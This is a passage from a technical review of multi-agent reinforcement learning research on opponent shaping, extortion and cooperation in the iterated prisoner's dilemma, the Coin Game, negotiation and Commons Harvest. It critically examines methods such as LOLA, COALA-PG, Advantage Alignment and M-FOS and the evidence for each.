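Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents with pairs of naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) and in matching pennies. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. The table gives the results at the end of 50 training runs:

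| Learning rule | IPD: tit-for-tat | IPD: reward per round | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

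Mutual defection gives −2 per round and mutual cooperation −1, so the LOLA agents with exact gradients obtained 94% of the possible gain from cooperating. The tit-for-tat percentages cannot be the share of pairs that cooperated. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated and the rest had defected, naive learners would have averaged about −1.8, not −1.98. The rewards are thus a safer measure of cooperation than the percentages.

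LOLA also changed the outcome in matching pennies, where players gain nothing from cooperating. Naive learners learned nearly deterministic policies that the other player could easily exploit, and their rewards varied widely. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent avoids exploiting a predictable opponent because doing so would make it vulnerable to the opponent's next learning step.

In the Coin Game, over 10 runs, naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour. Under the rules Foerster and colleagues used, an agent's average score per coin is *f* − 0.5, where *f* is the share of coins that go to the agent of the same colour. The agents therefore get 0.3 points per coin at 80% and 0.1 at 60%, compared with 0.5 under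 full cooperation.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in the IPD with a policy that can react to all earlier rounds. The policy uses a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that keeps a memory between rounds. Across 10 training runs with 16-round games, the agents' rates of cooperation after each possible outcome of the previous round came close to those of tit-for-tat. When two players choose by coin toss, the average update already moves them towards reciprocity, and these runs show that training can go on to produce it.

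Sorting the agents' choices by what happened in the previous round misses some of what a policy with memory can do. For instance, it would not show whether the agents forgive a second defection less readily than a first, or whether they defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

### Extortion

It is not obvious why these self-interested agents share the gains from cooperation equally. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trace the cooperation to extortion, in which a player forces a fixed, unequal division of the gains on its opponent. Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 that this is possible in the IPD.

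Meulemans and colleagues add 2 to each of the IPD payoffs used so far, so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Cooperating then costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the opponent cooperates in a share *y* of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 5*y*/7, and over a long game their average payoffs are

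$$\text{extortioner: }\;2y-\tfrac57y=\tfrac97y,\qquad\text{opponent: }\;2\cdot\tfrac57y-y=\tfrac37y.$$

The extortioner gets three times as much as the opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses. The opponent can only choose *y*, and its payoff is highest when it always cooperates. It then gets 0.43 per round and the extortioner gets 1.29, more than the extortioner would get from mutual cooperation.

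The extortioner can demand χ times the opponent's payoff by cooperating with probability (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. At χ = 1 the probability is 1, and the strategy is tit-for-tat. The player described earlier, who drew a naive learner into cooperating by returning 60% of its cooperation, was an extortioner with χ = 7.

A naive learner is an ideal victim, because against an extortioner its gradient points towards cooperation.

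### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied this with exact gradients in the IPD with one round of memory. Their "learning-aware" agent maximises its total return over the period in which a naive learner adapts to it, so its gradient includes its effect on each of the naive learner's updates.

Such agents learned to extort naive learners when trained against them, even when they started from pure defection. Press and Dyson's formulas fitted the learned policies well in 64 runs but did not fit random policies. The fit was not exact, partly because the agents also had a reason to make the naive learner adapt quickly.

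Meulemans and colleagues then let two of these extortioners train against each other, and both became cooperative. For example, if two players both use the 5/7 policy, they eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so extortion earns them nothing in the long run. But each faces an opponent who rewards cooperation. Cooperating once lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by 10/7 on average in the next, before discounting. Each agent's gradient therefore points towards more cooperation, for the same reason that a naive learner's does.

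Playing against naive learners therefore moves an agent from mutual defection towards extortion, while playing against other extortioners moves it from extortion towards cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in a group that also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other. Without naive learners in the group, they ended in mutual defection, because no agent could observe how its behaviour changed what another agent learned.

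With naive learners in the group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner cooperates, since this teaches the naive learner to cooperate more. Agents that started by cooperating about 1% of the time first learned to shape naive learners and later began cooperating with each other. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

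This account also explains why LOLA agents cooperate even when no naive learners are present. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's actual parameters. If the simulation covers only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which is itself trying to shape others. The update therefore reflects both the incentive to shape a learner and the effects of playing against another shaper.

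If this is right, looking further ahead should damage cooperation, because the imagined learner becomes less like the real opponent. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this with LOLA-DiCE, the version that can simulate several learning steps. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked 20 steps ahead earned little. The agents in these pairs were trying to extort each other, not simply defecting. When the researchers froze one of their policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the new learner. Results improved again when the update also included the ordinary gradient against the real opponent.

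### COALA-PG

Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) to use the same idea in games where exact gradients are unavailable. The agent plays a long series of games against a naive learner that updates its policy after each game. The agent's network retains information across the whole series, so the agent can detect how the opponent is changing and respond.

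A practical difficulty is that naive learners update from batches. The agent therefore plays *B* series in parallel against the same learner, and after each game the learner makes one update based on all *B* games. An action in one series has only a small effect on this update, about 1/*B* of the total, but the updated opponent then appears in all *B* series. The correct gradient of the agent's average return is

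$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_t\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\left(\frac1B R_{i,t}+\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}F_{j,t}\right)\right].$$

Here *h* is the history of series *i* so far, *R* is the agent's reward in the rest of the current game, and *F* is its reward in all later games of series *j*. An action receives credit for later rewards in every series because it helped to change the opponent in all of them.

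M-FOS, the earlier meta-learning method, leaves out the factor 1/*B* in front of *R*. With *B* = 16, as in the IPD experiments, it gives the current game 16 times too much weight. Defection brings a higher reward in the current game, while the benefits of shaping come later, so the error favours defection.

COALA-PG needs neither second derivatives nor access to the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule, but it does need many rounds of play. In the IPD, each of the 3,000 training iterations used 128 opponents, 16 parallel series per opponent, 20 games per series and 10 rounds per game, or 409,600 rounds for each agent.

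Four COALA-PG agents trained in a group where three quarters of their opponents were naive learners. The agents were not told which opponents were naive and had to infer it from their behaviour. They learned to cooperate with each other. They defected when the researchers removed the naive learners, or replaced the gradient with either the M-FOS version or one that ignored the parallel series. These results come from five runs per method, and COALA-PG's developers implemented the competing methods themselves. M-FOS had produced cooperation in its original experiments, which used exact returns and much simpler policies.

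In a separate experiment where all the opponents were naive learners, COALA-PG agents extorted them. Over a series, the agents first taught their opponents to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation towards the end, when the agents had little future reward left to lose.

The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two agents share an orchard and a river. Each apple is worth one point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and no apples grow once there are three patches of it. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better if the other cleans. An agent can also "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods, because the river was cleaner. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents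 shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the other methods did.

### Learning to adapt within a game

COALA-PG still separates naive learners, which update often, from learning-aware agents, which update slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, from the same team at Google, later argued in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that one agent can play both roles. A neural network with memory can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Within a game, the agent therefore behaves like a naive learner. Between games, training changes its parameters, and through these slower changes the agent can learn to exploit the way other agents adapt.

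To encourage such adaptation, Weis and colleagues varied the opponents. Their agents played IPD games of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against fixed players. Each fixed player followed five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents did not know which type of opponent they faced and had to work out a good response from its moves.

The researchers trained the agents with two methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard policy gradient method with no term for the opponent's learning. The second is their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then raises the probability of actions that lead to higher returns. Averaged over 10 runs, both methods led the learning agents to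 cooperate.

Two changes to the set-up each removed the cooperation. In the first, agents received a description of the opponent's policy if it was a fixed player and a marker if it was another learner. They no longer had to infer what kind of opponent they faced, and the learners defected against each other. In the second, the agents trained without the fixed players and again ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the second comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing the fixed players, because the researchers also pretrained the network on sequences of random moves instead of the original games.

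Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation step by step:

- An agent trained only against fixed players learned to identify its opponent and find a good response within a single game.
- When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.
- When two such extortioners trained against each other, they began to cooperate, first within games and then from one game to the next.

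The extortioner in the second step earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The ability to adapt, which makes cooperation possible in this account, therefore also makes a frozen agent exploitable.

The last step was less reliable with A2C. The two extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. The mixed group, where agents kept meeting fixed players, produced more stable cooperation. The experiments cover only the IPD, so it is not known whether varied opponents are enough to produce cooperation in games where cooperating takes a sequence of actions.

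Advantage Alignment already has a term for reciprocity in its update, so it does not depend on this mix of opponents. Weis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, have to learn from experience how others respond.

### Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy

Most of these experiments involve two agents at a time. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation by Hou and colleagues of companies and investors under climate change. By default there are five companies and three investors. Each year for 100 years, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts can destroy part of the companies' capital. The probability of each type of event in year *t* is

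$$P_t=\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}+P_0,$$

where *U* is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far, λ is how effective that spending is, and μ and *P*₀ are constants. Every company benefits from a lower risk, but the one that mitigates bears the cost.

The original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Investors with an overwhelming incentive to favour companies that mitigate produced about the same total wealth as investors interested only in profit. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma arises only when λ, the effectiveness of mitigation, lies in an intermediate range. Below that range, mitigation is not worthwhile even for the group, and above it, each company will pay for mitigation out of self-interest. They multiplied λ by 70 for their main experiments, so the results apply to an economy where mitigation works far better than Hou and colleagues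 assumed.

Advantage Alignment agents reached higher total wealth than PPO agents, including those whose investors had an added incentive to support mitigation. They also distributed investment more evenly across companies. Both groups brought the final climate risk down to 0.48, the lowest value the simulation allows, but the Advantage Alignment agents spent less on mitigation.

The profit-seeking PPO agents spent too much, which is odd for a social dilemma, where one would expect selfish agents to contribute too little. The researchers found that Advantage Alignment agents concentrated their spending at critical times and shared the costs, while PPO agents did not coordinate. The improvement therefore seems to come more from better coordination than from overcoming a temptation to free-ride.

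Part of the coordination may come from parameter sharing. All the Advantage Alignment companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, whereas each PPO agent had its own. The researchers chose this comparison because sharing parameters made Advantage Alignment more stable but harmed PPO. Each method was therefore tested in the setup that suited it better, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the learning rule from that of sharing parameters.

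The study also compared Advantage Alignment with PPO agents that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. One version trained each agent independently, and another, MAPPO, used a central critic. With more than two companies and two investors, these agents no longer found the policies that maximised total wealth, while Advantage Alignment still found them with up to 10 agents. The researchers hypothesise that with more agents, the summed reward carries less information about what any one agent's action contributed.

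They offer a further explanation for the success of Advantage Alignment, based on errors in the critics. While an agent is improving, its critic lags behind and underestimates its returns, so its estimated advantages are positive on average. Let *b* be the average of the resulting past sum. The modified advantage then contains the term

$$\beta\gamma b\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t,$$

which rewards agent *i* for helping the others regardless of how they have treated it. If βγ*b* = 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of rewards. As the critic catches up, *b* approaches zero and the agent's generosity again depends on its treatment.

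The argument requires returns to rise early in training. They may well rise in an economy where untrained agents waste their capital. In the IPD, however, returns fall from −1.5 to −2 per round if both players start by choosing actions with equal probability and drift towards defection. A critic that lags would then overestimate the returns, and the bias would favour harming the opponent.

### When separately trained agents meet

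Agents that learn together can settle on any convention that works between them. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that this makes joint training a poor guide to how well agents from different developers would cooperate. The IPD doesn't reveal this problem because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. Many real negotiations have several, and the parties disagree about which is best.

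Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Opponent chooses Bach | Opponent chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to choose the same concert. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Choosing by a coin toss that both players can see would give the highest product of their expected payoffs. Each of these three options follows from a reasonable idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where separately trained agents follow different ideas of fairness.

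A cross-play test compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs drawn from different training runs. In the IPD, LOLA agents cooperated in both cases. In the concert game, LOLA reached Bach in some runs and Stravinsky in others. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but an agent that had learned Bach failed to coordinate with one that had learned Stravinsky. Results averaged only over pairs that trained together would not have shown this failure, however many runs they included.

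The concert game is not a social dilemma, because neither player gains by betraying the other, so Stastny and colleagues also designed a Coin Game variant that is one. Two agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. The other agent can take different coins alone as compensation. Here too, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same idea of fairness and sharply when they followed different ones. Performance was even worse when agents punished defection, since they sometimes mistook the other's idea of a fair share for an attempt to cheat.

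The evidence for Advantage Alignment is not yet enough to answer this objection. Duque and colleagues paired agents from different training runs in their Coin Game and negotiation tournaments, but both games have an obvious fair solution, in which each agent takes what is worth more to it. In the investment study, companies and investors might well disagree about how to divide the gains, but the agents played only with their training partners.

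Stastny and colleagues' own remedy is to make agents flexible by giving each one a list of acceptable welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the group. When an agent detects that its opponent is following a different function, it picks again from its list instead of punishing the opponent. In the concert game, pairs of agents using this method failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. The method requires a list written in advance, a hand-coded rule for switching, and knowledge of the other agent's rewards.

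Flexibility can also lower an agent's payoff. If the agent in the table accepts either concert and its opponent insists on Stravinsky, they will settle on Stravinsky, and the agent gets 2 instead of 4. Developers who expect their agents to face flexible opponents therefore have a reason to train stubborn agents, but two stubborn agents with different preferences get nothing.

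## Trained policies tested against fixed opponents

An agent that cooperates with its training partner might cooperate with anyone, including a player that always defects. To test this, researchers freeze the trained policies and enter them in a league, where each policy plays all the others and a few simple fixed players, usually Always Cooperate, Always Defect and one that moves at random. They then calculate each policy's average reward against each opponent.

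For the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), we can work out the league table for some well-known strategies by hand. The table gives the row player's long-run average payoff per round. "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

| Policy | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against random play | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
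| Always Defect | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Grim | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A policy passes if it scores about −1 against itself and about −2 against Always Defect. The policy's input doesn't identify its opponent, so it can pass only by responding differently to cooperation and defection. A pass therefore shows that the frozen policy can retaliate.

A league of fixed opponents does not show how well the policy retaliates. Tit-for-tat and Grim score differently only against random play, where Grim scores higher. But if two trained agents played Grim and sometimes moved at random, the first random defection would end cooperation for good. The average over the whole table is also a poor guide, because Always Defect averages −1.25, which is higher than tit-for-tat's −1.375. And none of the fixed players looks for a weakness, so a league would miss the player described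 earlier who defects every other round to avoid punishment.

### The Coin Game league

Aghajohari and colleagues used this design in *LOQA*, with 10 training runs per method on a three-by-three grid. LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for two players who always cooperate. Against Always Defect, LOQA agents averaged −0.05 and POLA agents −0.03.

These losses are small compared with the −0.31 that Aghajohari and colleagues measured in *Best Response Shaping* for an agent that never retaliates. With a penalty of 2 for a lost coin, two players who both grab every coin average zero, so the LOQA and POLA agents defended themselves almost as well as players who defect from the start.

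Duque and colleagues entered Advantage Alignment in a league with LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, the meta-learning method. They paired 10 training runs of each method with 10 of every other, for 50 episodes of 16 steps. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with Always Cooperate, and Always Defect did not exploit them. They performed about as well as LOQA agents, so the Coin Game gives no clear reason to prefer their behaviour. The newer method's advantages are a simpler update and its use with continuous actions.

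The episodes lasted only 16 steps. At 0.35 points per step, a cooperating agent collects five or six coins in that time, so there is time for only a few thefts and acts of retaliation. A league of such games can show whether an agent retaliates at all, but it provides little evidence about whether cooperation recovers afterwards.

Averaging over training runs can also hide how individual agents behave. When Aghajohari and colleagues listed the six POLA runs in *Best Response Shaping* separately, they found two kinds of agent. Two runs exploited Always Cooperate and other POLA runs but could not cooperate with themselves. The other four cooperated with themselves, but other POLA runs exploited them. The average suggests an agent that is moderately cooperative and moderately hard to exploit, which describes none of the six. Running many episodes per pairing doesn't fix this, because it only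 measures the same few agents more precisely.

### Why not exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Advantage Alignment trains agents to maximise their own reward, yet its agents cooperate with Always Cooperate, which would never punish them for defecting. A player who grabs every coin against an equally quick unconditional cooperator gets all the coins of its own colour and half of the others. That gives it 0.75 points per coin that appears, compared with 0.5 for cooperating. A self-interested agent that knew it was playing Always Cooperate would therefore defect.

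One explanation is that the agent cannot tell Always Cooperate from tit-for-tat, since the two behave identically until someone defects. The agent would have to defect to find out, and against tit-for-tat it would lose more than it gained. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if unconditional cooperators are common enough. Advantage Alignment agents train against current and past versions of themselves, and once those versions have learned to retaliate, testing them rarely increases the agent's reward.

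If this explanation is right, the agents' restraint comes from their training partners, not from concern for the opponent. Agents that regularly met unconditional cooperators in training might learn to test for them and exploit them. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained only against fixed players learned to identify an opponent and adapt to it within a game. The league results can't show whether the explanation holds for Advantage Alignment, because a benevolent agent and one that never learned to exploit cooperators would get the same score against Always Cooperate.

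Whether such restraint is desirable depends on the aim. Zhao and colleagues define reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if others cooperate, which means an agent should cooperate with Always Cooperate. An agent that exploits Always Cooperate, as two of the POLA runs did, behaves more like one that only maximises its own reward.

### Larger grids

On a larger grid, an agent needs more steps to reach a coin and more steps to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by acting at random. Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids of up to seven by seven, with three runs each. They multiplied each score by the greatest possible distance between an agent and a coin (2 on the smallest grid and 6 on the largest) and set three standards:

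| Lowest passing score | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing each other | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Playing Always Defect | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The weak standard does not require retaliation. The unconditional cooperator meets it on the three-by-three grid, where its −0.31 becomes −0.62, well above −1.2, but it fails the medium and strong standards.

All LOQA runs met the strong standard on grids up to six by six, and two of three met it at seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than three by three. LOQA also reached each standard at least 10 times faster.

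The gap is large, but the test favoured LOQA in some respects. Aghajohari and colleagues set the strong standard with LOQA's high scores in mind. They used the published settings for POLA and M-FOS on every grid but gave LOQA a larger batch size than in the league to reduce noise. A run also counted as successful once it met a standard, even if its behaviour later got worse. Duque and colleagues did not repeat this test with Advantage Alignment and used different games instead.

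The *LOQA* experiments also give some evidence that self-play and training against stored past versions of the agent help a policy pass these tests. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed either one, the trained agents still worked, but they cooperated less with themselves and lost more to Always Defect.

### The negotiation game

In the original negotiation game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a set of items, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Duque and colleagues replaced this with a series of rounds in which both agents state their claims at the same time. Each agent claims an amount between 0 and 5 of every item. If an agent values an item at *v* and claims *p*, and its opponent claims *q*, the agent's reward for that item is

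$$r=\frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\;p+q)}.$$

The agents share the item in proportion to their claims, but part of it is wasted if the claims add up to less than 5. For example, if both claim 1, each gets a fifth and the rest is lost. Without the maximum in the formula, two claims of 1 would have the same result as two claims of 5.

A higher claim always increases an agent's own share, so in a single round each agent does best by claiming 5 of everything. But the agents value the items differently, and in the experiments one agent values an item at 5 while the other values it at 1. Duque and colleagues define Always Cooperate as claiming 5 of the items the agent values more and 1 of the others, and Always Defect as claiming 5 of everything.

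Take two items, one that each agent prefers. Two cooperators each get 25/6 from their preferred item and 1/6 from the other, or 4.33 in total. The full set of payoffs, with the agent's own first, is:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| Agent defects | 4.67, 2.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with a weaker temptation to defect. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 0.33 and lowers its opponent's by 1.67, five times as much. In the IPD, the opponent's loss is only twice the agent's gain. Cooperating in every round is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat when the discount factor is at least 1/5, compared with 1/2 in the IPD. An agent needs to reciprocate much less than in the IPD to make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent.

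Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with PPO. Ordinary PPO agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, so they did poorly against each other. However, they exploited PPO agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

The agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs did not retaliate because retaliating would have lowered that sum. Suppose the opponent claims 5 of everything and the agent cooperates. If the agent raised its claim from 1 to 5 on the item that the opponent prefers, it would gain 0.33 and the opponent would lose 1.67, so the sum would fall by 1.33.

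Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and Duque and colleagues report that Always Defect could not exploit them. In the sample game they published, both agents began by claiming too much and gradually reduced their claims, unlike tit-for-tat players, who cooperate from the start. Two strict copiers that began with high claims would have kept making them, so at least one agent must have lowered its claim before seeing its opponent do so. This is less risky when claims are continuous, because an agent can start with a small concession.

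The finding on exploitation is weaker than it sounds, because an unconditional cooperator loses little against Always Defect in the negotiation game. It gets 2.67, which is 0.33 less than an agent that defects in return. That loss is a quarter of the gain from mutual cooperation. In the IPD, an unconditional cooperator gets −3 against Always Defect instead of −2, a loss as large as the whole gain from mutual cooperation.

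Against Always Defect, Duque and colleagues report scores of 0.25 for Always Cooperate and 0.30 for Always Defect. Dividing the payoffs above by 10, the most that the two agents can earn together, also gives 0.30 for Always Defect, but it gives 0.27 for Always Cooperate. Always Cooperate would score 0.25 if it claimed none of the less valued items, so the experiments may have used a slightly more generous cooperator than the text describes. In either case, the two strategies score within 0.05 of each other against Always Defect, while mutual cooperation scores between 0.43 and 0.50.

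The defector's own score would be a better measure. Always Defect gets 4.67 against an unconditional cooperator and 3.00 against an agent that retaliates fully. This 1.67 difference is five times the difference in the victim's score, and the defector's score also shows whether it benefits from exploiting the agent.

The results may also depend on which saved version of each agent Duque and colleagues entered. Choosing the version with the highest return favours those that happened to be cooperating when saved, but does not directly favour those that retaliate.

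### Commons Harvest

Duque and colleagues ran their largest test in Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot 2.0 collection of multi-agent test environments. Seven agents move among six apple bushes and get 1 point for every apple they eat. An eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby, and it never grows back if there are none, so agents that strip a bush destroy it. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can "zap" other agents.

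In the test, five copies of the trained policy share the bushes with two greedy agents that the policy did not train with. Only the average return of the five copies counts. Duque and colleagues put this return, *R*, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a reference agent scores 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

The reference is an "exploiter", a self-interested agent trained for a billion steps. Its return is not the highest possible, so a group that harvests more sustainably can score above 1. Duque and colleagues give scores for two test scenarios:

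| Method | First scenario | Second scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment (with PPO) | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Actor-critic, prosocial version | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Actor-critic | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Exploiter | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These figures are inconsistent, because the reference agent should score 1 by definition, but the exploiter scores 0.91 and 0.76. Either the reference was a different agent or its return changed when Duque and colleagues tested it again. Neither explanation would change the ranking within each scenario, and Advantage Alignment scored almost twice as high as the exploiter in both.

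PPO with summed rewards scored lower than every other trained method, but exploitation is only one possible reason. Duque and colleagues show sample games in which the bushes died sooner with the summed-reward agents than with Advantage Alignment agents, so the summed-reward agents may never have learned to preserve the apples. The summed reward may also have given each of the seven agents too little information about its own contribution, as researchers suspected in the investment simulation. Encouraging cooperation did not always lower the score, since the prosocial version of the actor-critic method did better than the selfish one.

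Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, Duque and colleagues selected the best agent from 10 training runs and tested it 100 times. The figure of 1.63 is that agent's score. The 100 tests measure it precisely, but not how a typical run would perform. If scores across runs were normally distributed, the best of 10 would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Duque and colleagues do not report the mean or the spread across runs, so we cannot estimate how much of the lead over other methods would remain in a typical run.

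They also trained agents with different values of β, the weight on the Advantage Alignment term. Setting β = 1 produced the policy with the best test score. Its agents guarded their bushes, zapped anyone who came close and ate with moderate restraint. This resembles defending property more than tit-for-tat, because the agents zapped visitors without waiting to see whether they were greedy.

At β = 2, the agents moved between bushes and ate only some of the apples on each. This setting gave the group its highest return but left it vulnerable to greedy opponents, so the experimenter had to choose between the most cooperative policy and the best-defended one when setting β. Unless Duque and colleagues fixed β in advance, they chose it knowing the test results, which would make 1.63 a somewhat optimistic estimate for new opponents.

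### An attempt to reproduce the method

Duque and colleagues produced all these scores for their own method, and Lee and colleagues were unable to reproduce it. For a tournament, Lee and colleagues retrained earlier shaping methods using their original settings and checked the resulting policies before admitting them. None of the three Advantage Alignment runs passed. LOQA also failed, so they left both methods out.

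The checks appear to have used the IPD, so they do not directly contradict the results in the other games. Three runs are also too few to show that the method itself is unreliable, since a mistake in the reproduction could make all of them fail. For example, the published formula differs from the weighting that Duque and colleagues used in practice, so someone who followed the formula would train a different algorithm. But the IPD is the simplest game in which Duque and colleagues reported success, with 10 runs that came close to tit-for-tat, and a robust method should be easiest to reproduce there.

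## Tests against opponents that learn to exploit

Leagues of fixed opponents leave out adversaries that look for an agent's weaknesses. Such an adversary can train against the agent's frozen policy or try to exploit the way the agent learns. A good result against one kind of adversary is little evidence of how the agent will do against the other.

### LOLA against higher-order LOLA

Foerster and colleagues set learning rules against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), using exact gradients. They compared naive learners, LOLA agents and second-order LOLA agents, which assume that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA. The table gives the rewards per round:

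| Agent | Opponent | Agent's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

We can treat the choice of learning rule as a game. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 if the opponent is naive, and from −1.54 to −1.04 if the opponent uses LOLA. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA against a LOLA opponent lowers the reward from −1.04 to −1.17. So if both players use LOLA, neither gains by switching to either of the other rules.

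Foerster and colleagues took this to suggest that a pair of LOLA agents is stable among gradient-based learning rules, and that there would be no arms race of ever higher orders. They offered no proof, and their evidence covers three rules in one game at one step size. Willi and colleagues later found that the effect of raising the order depends strongly on the look-ahead rate, so the results in the last row of the table might differ at another rate.

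LOLA also earned the most in an IPD tournament against four older learning algorithms, but none of them was designed to steer its opponent. Foerster and colleagues expected that some method would exploit LOLA the way LOLA exploits naive learners, unless LOLA was an equilibrium among learning rules. They suggested that an adversary might find such a method by global search instead of by following gradients.

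### M-FOS: treating the opponent's learning as the environment

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, carried out such a search. Their method, M-FOS, trains a "meta-policy" that chooses the agent's policy for each game in a long series, while the opponent learns from one game to the next. If *f* is the opponent's learning rule and μ is the meta-policy, with parameters ω, the training problem is

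$$\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V^1(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t)\right],\qquad\theta_1^{t+1}\sim\mu_\omega(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t),\qquad\theta_2^{t+1}=f(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t).$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the learning opponent is part of the environment. M-FOS has to play against *f* many times, but it doesn't need to differentiate *f* or know its formula. In the IPD, the meta-policy is a small network that takes both players' probabilities of cooperating as input and outputs the agent's next set of five. Each series lasts 100 updates, so the agent can accept a loss early on to change how the opponent plays and earn more later.

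Lu and colleagues trained a separate meta-policy against each opponent:

| Opponent | M-FOS's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Any player can secure −2 per round by always defecting, and a player whose opponent gets at least −2 can average at most −0.5. M-FOS nearly reached this limit against the naive learner, although each series began with random policies. It also pushed the naive learner's score below −2, which no fixed policy could do to an opponent that replied optimally.

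M-FOS achieved this by changing its policy faster than the naive learner could adapt. It first played something close to tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner takes one gradient step per game, so it kept adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

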